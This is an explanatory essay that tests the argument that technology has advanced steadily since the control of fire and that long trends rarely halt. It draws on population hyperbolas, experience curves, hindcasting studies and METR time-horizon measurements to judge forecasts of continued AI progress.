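# Has AI progress been steady since the invention of fire, and do technological trends stop abruptly?

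## What the claim says and what would count as a halt

Technological forecasting is the attempt to estimate how a technology will develop. Its simplest method is extrapolation: take the past path of some measured quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and extend the line. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on extrapolation a good deal, since nobody has a full theory of why AI systems improve at the pace they do. One argument in this field stretches the method across a large part of human prehistory. It has two premises and a conclusion:

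1. Technology, with AI as its latest part, has advanced steadily since people first controlled fire.
2. Trends with long records rarely stop abruptly.
3. So people should expect AI progress to continue.

The argument has no standard version and no particular author, but published writers have defended parts of it, mostly in a more careful form.

The closest match to the premise about fire is Max Roser's timeline in *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023). It starts with the first stone tools 3.4 million years ago and puts the control of fire about 1 million years ago. Agriculture, writing and the wheel all fall within the last 12,000 years, several thousand years apart. The inventions after 1800 are so close together that Roser had to stretch the scale to fit them in. He describes the last few millennia as "a continuous acceleration of technological change", which is not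 what most people mean by steady.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* addresses the premise about long trends. It responds to people who answer every rising AI chart by saying that growth always levels off in the end. The post agrees, but argues that this doesn't help much, because growth won't necessarily level off just when someone is looking at the chart. For a trend whose causes nobody understands, its default is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The post counts from around 2019, when most people date the start of the current run of AI progress, rather than from the invention of fire.

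Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, predicts that computing power will keep growing and that AI will keep progressing with it. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), he traces the growth in computing power from 2010 and writes that "if this trend continues, so does progress in AI". The version that MIT Technology Review published, which climateerinvest's *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) reposts in part, is blunter about the doubters: "The skeptics keep predicting walls. And they keep being wrong".

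These two published cases for continued AI progress therefore rest on about seven and fifteen years of data. The argument from fire adds a million more years, but whether they strengthen the case depends on what "steady" means.

### Readings of "steady"

"Steady" might mean only that nothing ever interrupted progress. This reading is the easiest to defend, but it predicts the least. Roser says that for most of the past, the technologies people grew up with were still central to their lives in old age. Progress that slow may never have been interrupted, but anyone living through it would have seen a standstill. AI could also stand still for a human lifetime and count as steady in this sense.

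A stronger reading is that the growth rate stayed constant. A quantity that grows by the same factor in every equal period grows exponentially, and on a logarithmic scale (where each step up the axis multiplies the value instead of adding to it) its path is a straight line. The usual way to state the speed is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. With a starting value Q₀ and a doubling time T, the value after a time t is

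Q(t) = Q₀ · 2^(t/T)

The constant-rate reading is hard to apply to everything since fire. Suppose some index of technology has risen a trillion-fold in a million years. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so at a constant rate the index doubled every 25,000 years. By Suleyman's figures, the computing work that goes into the largest AI models also rose a trillion-fold, from about 10¹⁴ operations to over 10²⁶, but it did so between 2010 and 2025, doubling every four and a half months. The two rates need not match, because the index covers a whole civilisation's technology and Suleyman's figures cover one ingredient of one field. But in that case, a million years of slow doubling is very little evidence of how long the fast doubling will last.

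The remaining reading is that the growth rate has itself kept rising, which is what writers on technology tend to mean by constant acceleration. (In physics, constant acceleration gives a quantity that grows with the square of time, and its percentage growth falls. That is not the idea here.) Roser's description belongs under this reading, and so does the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". The standard mathematical form is hyperbolic growth, which arises when the growth rate is proportional to the size the quantity has already reached:

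dQ/dt = kQ², which has the solution Q(t) = 1 / (k(t* − t))

Here k is a constant and t* is a fixed date. Q doubles every time the time left until t* halves. With 100 years left, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, then 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within the century.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before t*. This is a problem for the argument if the acceleration is hyperbolic, because acceleration is the reading that best fits Roser's timeline. After the break, growth could be exponential, slow, or zero.

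Progress could also mix steady growth with breaks in trend. A commenter on the newsletter Roots of Progress was unsure whether progress is one smooth faster-than-exponential curve or a series of exponential stretches, and mentioned a paper in which Robin Hanson models long-run growth as such a series. If the series is the better description, progress has been steady only within each stretch, and the trend has broken several times, each time shifting to a new rate.

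### Slowdowns, halts and plateaus

The premise about long trends depends on what counts as an abrupt stop, or halt. A halt is a fall in the growth rate to near zero within a few doubling times. A slowdown is a lasting fall that still leaves substantial growth. The definition of a halt uses doubling times instead of years because what counts as abrupt depends on how quickly a technology develops. Three years is a very short time in the history of stone tools, but AI computing work doubles eight times in three years at the average rate that Suleyman's figures imply.

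A plateau is a period in which a measure barely rises, whether or not growth resumes later. It can begin with a halt, but it can also follow a long, gentle slowdown with no abrupt stop. An S-curve, or sigmoid, is growth that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Someone who believes AI is on an S-curve expects its growth to end, but can still agree that long trends rarely halt.

A slowdown and a halt lead to very different results. If a quantity that stands at 1 today keeps doubling every year, it will reach 2^5 = 32 in five years. If its doubling time lengthens to two years, it will reach 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If growth halts now, it will still be at 1.

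If trends of this kind do not halt, the value after five years will not be 1, but it could still be 5.7 or anything else between 1 and 32. A value of 5.7 is less than a fifth of what the old trend would have produced, and on that slower path the quantity takes ten years to reach 32 instead of five. So the step from "long trends rarely stop abruptly" to "AI progress will continue" is sound only if "continue" means that some growth will go on. It does not establish that the old rate will hold, and most of the forecasts people care about, such as the year in which AI systems can do a particular job, depend on the rate.

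Astral Codex Ten applies Lindy's law to the time before a trend "changes shape", which includes slowdowns as well as halts. This is a stronger claim than the similar premise that technological trends don't stop abruptly. A defender has to explain why the old rate should persist, and a list of trends that never quite stopped is not enough.

Some people who expect less from AI are not predicting a halt either. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini thinks it is a mistake to dismiss either the possibility that language models are only getting started or the possibility that their capabilities will keep improving but never upend the world order. He expects something in between. The second possibility is compatible with a slowdown, and evidence that AI is still improving does not count against it.

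### Trends in inputs and trends in ability

Suleyman's essay also shows how a trend in one quantity can stand in for a trend in another. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model, is an input, as are the money and electricity that go into data centres. The conclusion about AI progress is about an output, namely what the finished systems can do.

Most of the essay's numbers measure inputs. A leading Nvidia chip performed 312 trillion operations a second in 2020, and its successor in 2024 performed 2,250 trillion. Network links between machines went from 200 gigabits a second in 2018 to 800 in 2025. Suleyman concludes that the resulting capabilities "seem quite easy to predict".

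To get from compute to capability, he explicitly relies on the scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute behind a model and the size of its errors. He sees no reason to think that these laws are anywhere near finished. He may be right, but that claim needs different evidence from the claim that compute will keep growing, because compute could keep doubling while each doubling adds less ability.

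AI systems could also keep improving after an input stops growing. Suleyman cites research showing that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If companies froze their compute, efficiency gains at that pace would still be equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in compute each year, for as long as they lasted.

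His forecast for the near future, another thousand-fold increase in "effective compute" by the end of 2028, also extrapolates inputs. He does not show his calculation, but extending two past trends gives a similar figure. In the magazine version, as reposted by climateerinvest, he says training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. From April 2026 to the end of 2028, that rate gives roughly an 80-fold increase and the eight-month halving gives another 17-fold, for a combined increase of about 1,400-fold. The forecast is only as reliable as the assumption that neither rate slows. It also contains no estimate of how much more a system with a thousand times the effective compute could do.

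### Two measures of what AI systems can do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled human needs for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers time human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, give an AI agent the same tasks, fit a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours.

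The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The index estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so a model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks.

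The two measures need different vocabulary. A time horizon is a number of minutes or hours, with a real zero, so it can meaningfully double. An index value, as Epoch AI puts it, "is an abstract number", so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80, and the index has no meaningful doubling time. Constant progress on the index means gaining the same number of points each year, a slowdown means gaining fewer, and a halt means that the yearly gain falls to nearly zero within a stated number of months or years.

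Neither measure covers everything people mean by AI progress. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check, which much paid work lacks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the time horizon reflects benchmark performance and greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Naam says the horizon for OpenAI's real internal work, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, AI's ability on easily checked tasks could stay on trend while its ability on other work fell behind, and whether AI progress had slowed would depend on the measure.

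A measure can also flatten because the test has run out of hard questions, so anyone who claims that progress has halted has to show that the test could still have measured further gains. METR warns that its readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their November 2026 update adds tasks that would take humans far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

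Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. A later model with four times the horizon, or two doublings more, would still fall inside it. A single release, whether disappointing or impressive, is therefore weak evidence of whether progress has halted or kept its old rate, and it takes several models to tell. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that she had not expected such a straight line and was not sure how long it would continue.

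## Whether progress has been steady since the control of fire

Roser's date for the control of fire, about 1 million years ago, comes from a single site, Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. Francesco Berna and colleagues examined sediments from the cave with microscopes and infrared light, and in 2012 they reported burned bone and plant ash in undisturbed layers of that age. Our World in Data quotes them describing this as the earliest secure evidence they know of for burning at an archaeological site.

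Burned bone shows that there was fire in the cave, but not that the occupants could light one or that other groups had fire too, and researchers who look for other signs arrive at very different dates. The primatologist Richard Wrangham infers that cooking began roughly 1.8 million years ago because *Homo erectus* had smaller teeth, and probably a smaller gut, than its ancestors, but no undisputed hearths are that old. Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa reviewed the European sites in 2011 and found no regular use of fire before about 400,000 to 300,000 years ago. In 2025, Rob Davis and colleagues reported pieces of pyrite, a mineral that throws sparks when struck with flint, near heated earth at Barnham in eastern England. The site is about 400,000 years old and provides the earliest good evidence that people made fire instead of collecting it.

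"Since fire" could therefore mean anything from 400,000 to 1.8 million years, but this hardly matters for the premise. At a constant growth rate, the trillion-fold index in the earlier example would have doubled every 10,000 or 45,000 years instead of every 25,000, and both figures are still far longer than the doubling times of modern technologies.

### Timelines of inventions

Roser's timeline places the control of fire 2.4 million years after the first stone tools. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, and people landed on the Moon 66 years later. The first gap is about 36,000 times as long as the second.

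A comparison of two gaps depends on the choice of inventions. The Moon landing built on powered flight, but the control of fire didn't build on stone tools in the same way. Early humans must also have invented things in wood, hide and plant fibre that rotted long ago. But for these biases to explain the whole contrast, some 36,000 inventions, each as important as the Moon landing, would have to be missing from the record of the 2.4 million years before fire. That is implausible, so the pace of invention has not been constant.

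The idea that progress accelerates according to a law predates computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed how quickly coal output was doubling and drew up a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known modern version. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that its successor builds on it and improves faster, so overall progress keeps speeding up. He applies the law from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in what he calls the Singularity.

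Part of his evidence is a set of milestone plots in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Each point represents an event, such as the origin of life or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which means that the gap after each event is roughly proportional to how long ago the event happened.

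One objection is that people who compile such lists remember the recent past better. Someone writing in 2005 will include the personal computer and leave out most of what seemed just as new in 1400. That alone would make recent events look closer together.

The other objection is that the geometry of the plot makes a downward slope hard to avoid. Suppose a list has 30 events, the oldest 4 billion years ago and the latest 40 years ago. The ages fall by a factor of 100 million over 29 steps, so on average each event is a little over half as old as the one before, and the gap between them is about 47% of the older event's age. If the ages fell by the same factor at every step, the points would lie exactly on a straight line. Uneven steps scatter the points, but a gap can never be longer than the older event's age, so the points can't stray far above the line. To avoid the downward slope, the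 compiler would have to space the events evenly, about 140 million years apart, and so list nothing between the dinosaurs and the personal computer.

The plot would also look much the same if someone had drawn it at another time. Events that happened 1 million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago have gaps of 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years between them, which form a perfect line heading for the present day. A scholar in 1700 who chose events at the same distances from 1700 would have drawn the same line, with progress becoming infinite in about 1700. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006).

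To answer the charge that he chose events to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists disagree about many events, but the trend looks similar in all of them. This answers that charge, but it is a weaker answer to the other two objections, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date and all their lists run from the remote past to the present. Kurzweil also cites measured quantities, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, which don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Those series are better evidence, but they cover little more than a century.

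The physicist Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the data show the middle of an S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Modis's own method has also gone wrong. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, though he said the number was only notional. The figure in the United States is now about 92%.

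### Von Foerster's population formula

Population figures avoid the problem of choosing milestones. They are also a rough index of technology for most of history, when the food supply limited how many people could live. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used them for what may be the most famous long-run extrapolation, in which the human population approaches infinity on the date given in the paper's full title, Friday, 13 November 2026.

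They started from the standard equation for a population of size N:

dN/dt = aN

Here a is the number of births minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the result is an S-curve like that of fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people might be different. Humans communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let a rise with N:

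a = a₀N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and k come from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), and integrating that gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite and K = (k/a₀)^k. If k is exactly 1, this is the hyperbola that the previous section described.

*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960) fitted its equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best-fitting values were k = 0.990, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years on the date. The typical error of the fit was about 7%. The .87 corresponds to the middle of November, but a margin of 5.5 years is too wide to identify a particular day. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

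In mid-1960, t₀ was 66.37 years away. That number to the power of 0.990 is 63.6, and 179 billion divided by 63.6 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The table shows the results for later years, United Nations estimates of the actual population, and the growth rate the formula requires, k/(t₀ − t).

| Mid-year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
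| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% a year |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% a year |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% a year |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% a year |

One month before the doomsday date, the formula gives about 2 trillion people. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion.

According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), critics wrote to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Yet for three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Nautilus reports on an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that hyperbolic growth beat the projections of professional demographers in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987, Umpleby published an article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, finds that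 the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday, while according to SciTechDaily it began to fall behind in about 1993.

The population growth rate had started falling much earlier. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper came out. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", Cohen says of von Foerster. The population was above the formula's prediction, and slower growth took decades to close the gap, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the slowdown about 30 years late.

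Growth slowed because people had fewer children. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science*, an article from the Czech public broadcaster, lists the causes that researchers mention most often: family planning, women's education, better access to contraception, the move to cities, and lower child mortality, which meant parents no longer needed many births to be confident that some children would survive. None of these is a shortage of food or space. The *Science* paper had suggested that people might deliberately lower the birth rate, and estimated that it would need to fall by about half. It has since fallen by slightly more than that.

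By the definitions in the previous section, this was a slowdown, not a halt. Population growth fell from a little over 2% a year to a little under 1% over some 60 years, while the population more than doubled. The trend had two thousand years of data behind it, but it failed soon after its discoverers published it, and the formula's population figure for 2020 was off by a factor of more than three.

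The two-thousand-year fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because quite different curves fit the same estimates. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, a curve with k at 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, with a doubling time of about 2,100 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with infinity in 2030. If he is right, the hyperbola describes fewer than three centuries. Birchenall also points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected the present-day population by the year 1000.

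The formula can be extended back to the control of fire. For 1 million years ago, it gives about 200,000 people, a plausible number that nobody can check. It also puts the first human at 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Why growth might have accelerated

Michael Kremer, an economist, gave the population curve a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He made two assumptions. The first is that technology limits population, so better technology soon leads to more people and not to richer ones. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use what one person invents, so technology improves faster when there are more people. If population N is proportional to technology, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to N, then

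dN/dt = gN²

for some constant g. This is hyperbolic growth again, now with a reason behind it.

Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in line with population for most of the record, which goes back to 1 million BCE. He also had something close to a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, the sea cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the joined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people mean more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them, and Kremer found that they had. This result is suggestive at best, because there are only a few cases and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

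Sergey Tsirel objects that people did not all invent at the same rate. Most inventions came from small areas in unusual periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and England during the Industrial Revolution, while huge populations elsewhere invented little. His objection counts against the simple version of the mechanism, but larger populations could still have had more chances to produce a place like Song China.

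The mechanism also explains why the acceleration could end around 1960. It requires every gain in technology to produce more people, but after about 1960 richer societies had fewer children instead. Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, argues that this broke the loop by slowing the growth of the population and the supply of new researchers. He adds that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers directly. On this account, the same mechanism explains both the slow growth of the past and the end of the acceleration, and neither is a law of nature.

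In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson models growth as a series of exponential phases rather than a single accelerating curve. He estimates that world output doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson cautiously concludes that another phase might begin within a century and that its doubling time might be days or weeks, but he is extrapolating from only two transitions.

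David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, also fits a single curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, but adds random shocks. Half of the model's simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. Roodman does not expect that to happen, and takes it as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the natural resources that production uses up. When he adds resources to the model, some of the simulated futures end in collapse.

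All of these models rely on the same estimates of population and output in the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the estimates for years before about 1500 are mostly guesswork. Most of the world had no censuses, so historians worked backwards from scattered clues, and sometimes from assumptions about how fast populations grow. Without trustworthy growth rates for the distant past, the data can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped with farming and again with industry. Even if he is right, growth was far slower for most of history than it is today. If the world economy had grown at 3% a year since the first farmers, it would have multiplied more than a hundredfold every 160 years, which is far too much growth for the estimates to have missed.

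### Flat stretches and regressions

Long-run curves look smooth because they have few data points, but the archaeological record shows less steady progress. The Wonderwerk fires date from the Acheulean, a period known for its stone handaxes, and people made handaxes of broadly similar design for more than a million years. They made some refinements, and perhaps many changes in materials that don't survive. But at almost any point in that period, a forecast of no change would have done well.

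The historian Ian Morris built an index that tracks the most developed societies in East and West since the last ice age. It combines the energy each person uses, the size of the largest city, the capacity for war, and the technology for handling information. In *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he explains that the lines for East and West appear to stay at zero until about 1800 and then rise almost vertically when plotted on a linear scale, but show a rise over thousands of years on a logarithmic one. For his work on the past few million years, Morris uses logarithmic scales for time as well, because the growth rate itself has increased.

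The index's Western score reached about 43 points under the Roman Empire in the first century, then fell, and did not clearly pass that level until the eighteenth century. By 2000 it was above 900. People who lived during those roughly 1,600 years would have made poor predictions if they had assumed that progress never stops, even though that assumption looks right over longer periods.

Some other reversals were more abrupt. Around 1200 BCE, Morris says, states collapsed from Greece to western Iran and down into Egypt. Population crashed with them, and the recovery took centuries. More than 30,000 years ago, hunter-gatherers at Sungir, northeast of Moscow, buried their dead in clothes covered with thousands of beads cut from bone and teeth and drilled by hand. Burials this elaborate would normally point to a rich chiefdom of a much later age, but at Sungir they stop after only a few.

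Morris still sees a rising trend, with each trough higher than the last and each peak higher than those before it. In his account, collapses have become more sudden and larger on his index, but recoveries have also become quicker. He attributes the recoveries to the fact that no collapse has ever covered the whole planet. After the Second World War, for instance, an intact North America could help rebuild Europe and East Asia.

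Unlike the index alone, this explanation weakens the argument from fire. Progress survived in the past partly because there were many separate societies, so a halt in one did not stop the others. Morris thinks that humanity is now running one global experiment, with nobody outside it to step in if it fails. The long record comes from a system with many independent parts, so it is weaker evidence about a field in which everyone depends on the same few suppliers and methods.

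### Effort, output and usefulness

Some writers do find steady progress in the record, but they measure something other than technological power. François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He notes that the number of scientists, their funding and the quality of their tools have all grown exponentially for a long time. If scientific progress accelerated itself, discoveries should have come faster and faster, but Chollet thinks the importance of what scientists discover in a typical year has stayed about the same.

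His explanation is that the obstacles grow as fast as the effort. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, newcomers need longer training to reach the frontier, and coordination gets harder as a field grows. If effort grows as 2^(t/D) and yearly output stays constant, output per unit of effort must shrink as 2^(−t/D), halving in the same time D that effort takes to double.

The weak point is that importance is measured by people's judgement. Someone comparing the physics of the 1920s with that of the 1990s may be rating surprise or fame more than usefulness. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known economic study of the question. It avoids this problem by measuring output as a growth rate, and it also found a steep decline. According to Fisher and Severini, it estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But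 Chollet takes constant output to mean an equal amount of progress each year, which is linear growth, whereas Bloom and colleagues take it to mean an equal percentage gain each year, which is exponential growth. Both fit the claim that researchers need more and more effort to keep output constant, but they lead to very different forecasts.

Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, put the same intuition into a formula in the late 1990s. Claasen's law holds that usefulness grows as the logarithm of technology:

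U = log T

If T is the number of operations a computer can do per second, a tenfold increase in T adds one unit of usefulness, U, whether T goes from a thousand to ten thousand or from a billion to ten billion. When T doubles at regular intervals, U rises by the same amount each time, so the people who use the machines would see steady improvement even though an engineer would see exponential growth.

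Claasen's law is a rule of thumb, since there is no agreed unit of usefulness. Applying it also doesn't make progress since fire steady. A logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, but not hyperbolic growth. If T = 1/(t* − t), then U = −log(t* − t), which still rises faster and faster as t approaches t*. If Hanson's phases are right, usefulness grew at a constant rate within each phase, but that rate became about 280 times higher with farming and another 60 times higher with industry.

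### One record, several expectations

The record therefore clearly rules out only one reading, that progress has been constant since the control of fire. Growth has been substantial, and its rate has risen over the very long run, with standstills and reversals along the way. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that this history can't settle what comes next.

They describe technological development in terms of innovations and bottlenecks, which are obstacles that hold up progress until someone finds a new idea. Both tend to increase as technology advances, bottlenecks because a more complicated world has more places where progress can get stuck. If bottlenecks grow faster, each innovation takes more time and effort than the last, and progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress continues fairly steadily. If innovations grow faster, each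 one makes the next easier, and progress keeps accelerating, as Kurzweil expects.

Each of these outcomes has some support in the past. The centuries up to 1960 look like the runaway case, at least in the population figures. The fall in research productivity and the slow productivity growth of rich countries in recent decades look more like stagnation. There is also a good case for steady growth if the data start in the mid-twentieth century. Fisher and Severini add that the world could move between the three outcomes.

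They conclude that people who disagree about the future of AI often disagree about how to read history, and that more technical knowledge would not settle the matter. That goes a little too far, because some of the disagreement is about checkable facts, such as whether a given bottleneck exists. But they are right that people's conclusions depend heavily on the period they choose. Kurzweil goes back to the Big Bang to find his law. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects much less from AI, refuses to forecast its effects more than ten years ahead.

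## Reasons to expect a long trend to continue

Progress has not been steady since the control of fire, but the argument's other premise, that long trends rarely stop abruptly, could still be true. People defend it in three main ways. Extrapolation has a fairly good track record when researchers test it on old data. Many technologies advance through a large number of small improvements, so the failure of any one does little harm. And according to Lindy's law, a trend's age is itself evidence that it will continue.

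### The track record of extrapolation

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the most thorough test of this kind. It uses the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, beer and milk. For many past dates, it extends each trend using only the data available by then and compares the forecast with what happened, a method known as hindcasting.

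The starting point is a general form of Moore's law. The original law was that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the general form, the cost of any technology falls by roughly the same percentage each year, but that percentage varies a great deal from one technology to another. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year, and the cost of milk in the United States by about 2%.

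Real costs don't fall smoothly, so the model adds random shocks:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Its forecast for next year starts from the current cost, so shocks accumulate, whereas a straight line drawn through the data implies that costs should soon return to the line after a jump.

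To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes and add τ times that amount to the latest value. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from misjudging the drift. The effect of a small error in the drift grows with every year of the forecast, but a longer record makes that error smaller.

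The two terms are equal when τ = m, so a forecast that reaches as far into the future as its data reach into the past has twice the error variance it would have if the drift were known. If the relevant record for AI starts in 2019, this applies to a forecast for 2033. For a 2028 forecast, the second term adds less than 30%.

For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond set m at 5, so each forecast used only six years of data. That gave them 8,212 possible forecasts, and they concentrated on the 6,391 with horizons of 20 years or less. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to come just before or after another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this correlation, θ, and found that 0.63 matched the errors. They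 chose the value to fit, but it is encouraging that one number worked for 53 technologies and for horizons from one year to 20.

They also tried longer records, up to 16 years, and the errors shrank about as much as the theory predicted. This result best supports the premise about long trends. If rates of improvement often changed, old data would mislead forecasters, and a longer record might make their forecasts worse.

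Solar panels show how wide the margins are. In 2013, a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The 33 yearly changes up to then gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The central forecast for five years later is 0.82 × e^(−0.5), or $0.50. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(5 + 25/33), or 0.36, for the logarithm of the cost, and the correction for correlated shocks raises it to 0.47. The true cost should fall within two standard deviations about 95% of the time, which puts it between the central forecast divided by 2.6 and the central forecast multiplied by 2.6. The same steps give the forecast for 15 years ahead.

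| Horizon | Central forecast | 95% band | Top of band divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (2018) | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 7 |
| 15 years (2028) | $0.18 | $0.03 to $1.22 | 44 |

Both bands include the 2013 price. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, which would mean 17 years without net progress, at about 5%. The chance is that high even though solar power has one of the clearest trends in their data and their model holds the underlying drift constant.

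### Time or production

In Moore's law, progress depends on time. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost per unit by the same percentage.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used hindcasting to compare six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one rule made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

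The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two rules are hard to tell apart. If cost falls over time as e^(−rt) and total production Q grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to Q^(−r/g), which is Wright's law. So when production grows exponentially, a technology that follows one rule also follows the other. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

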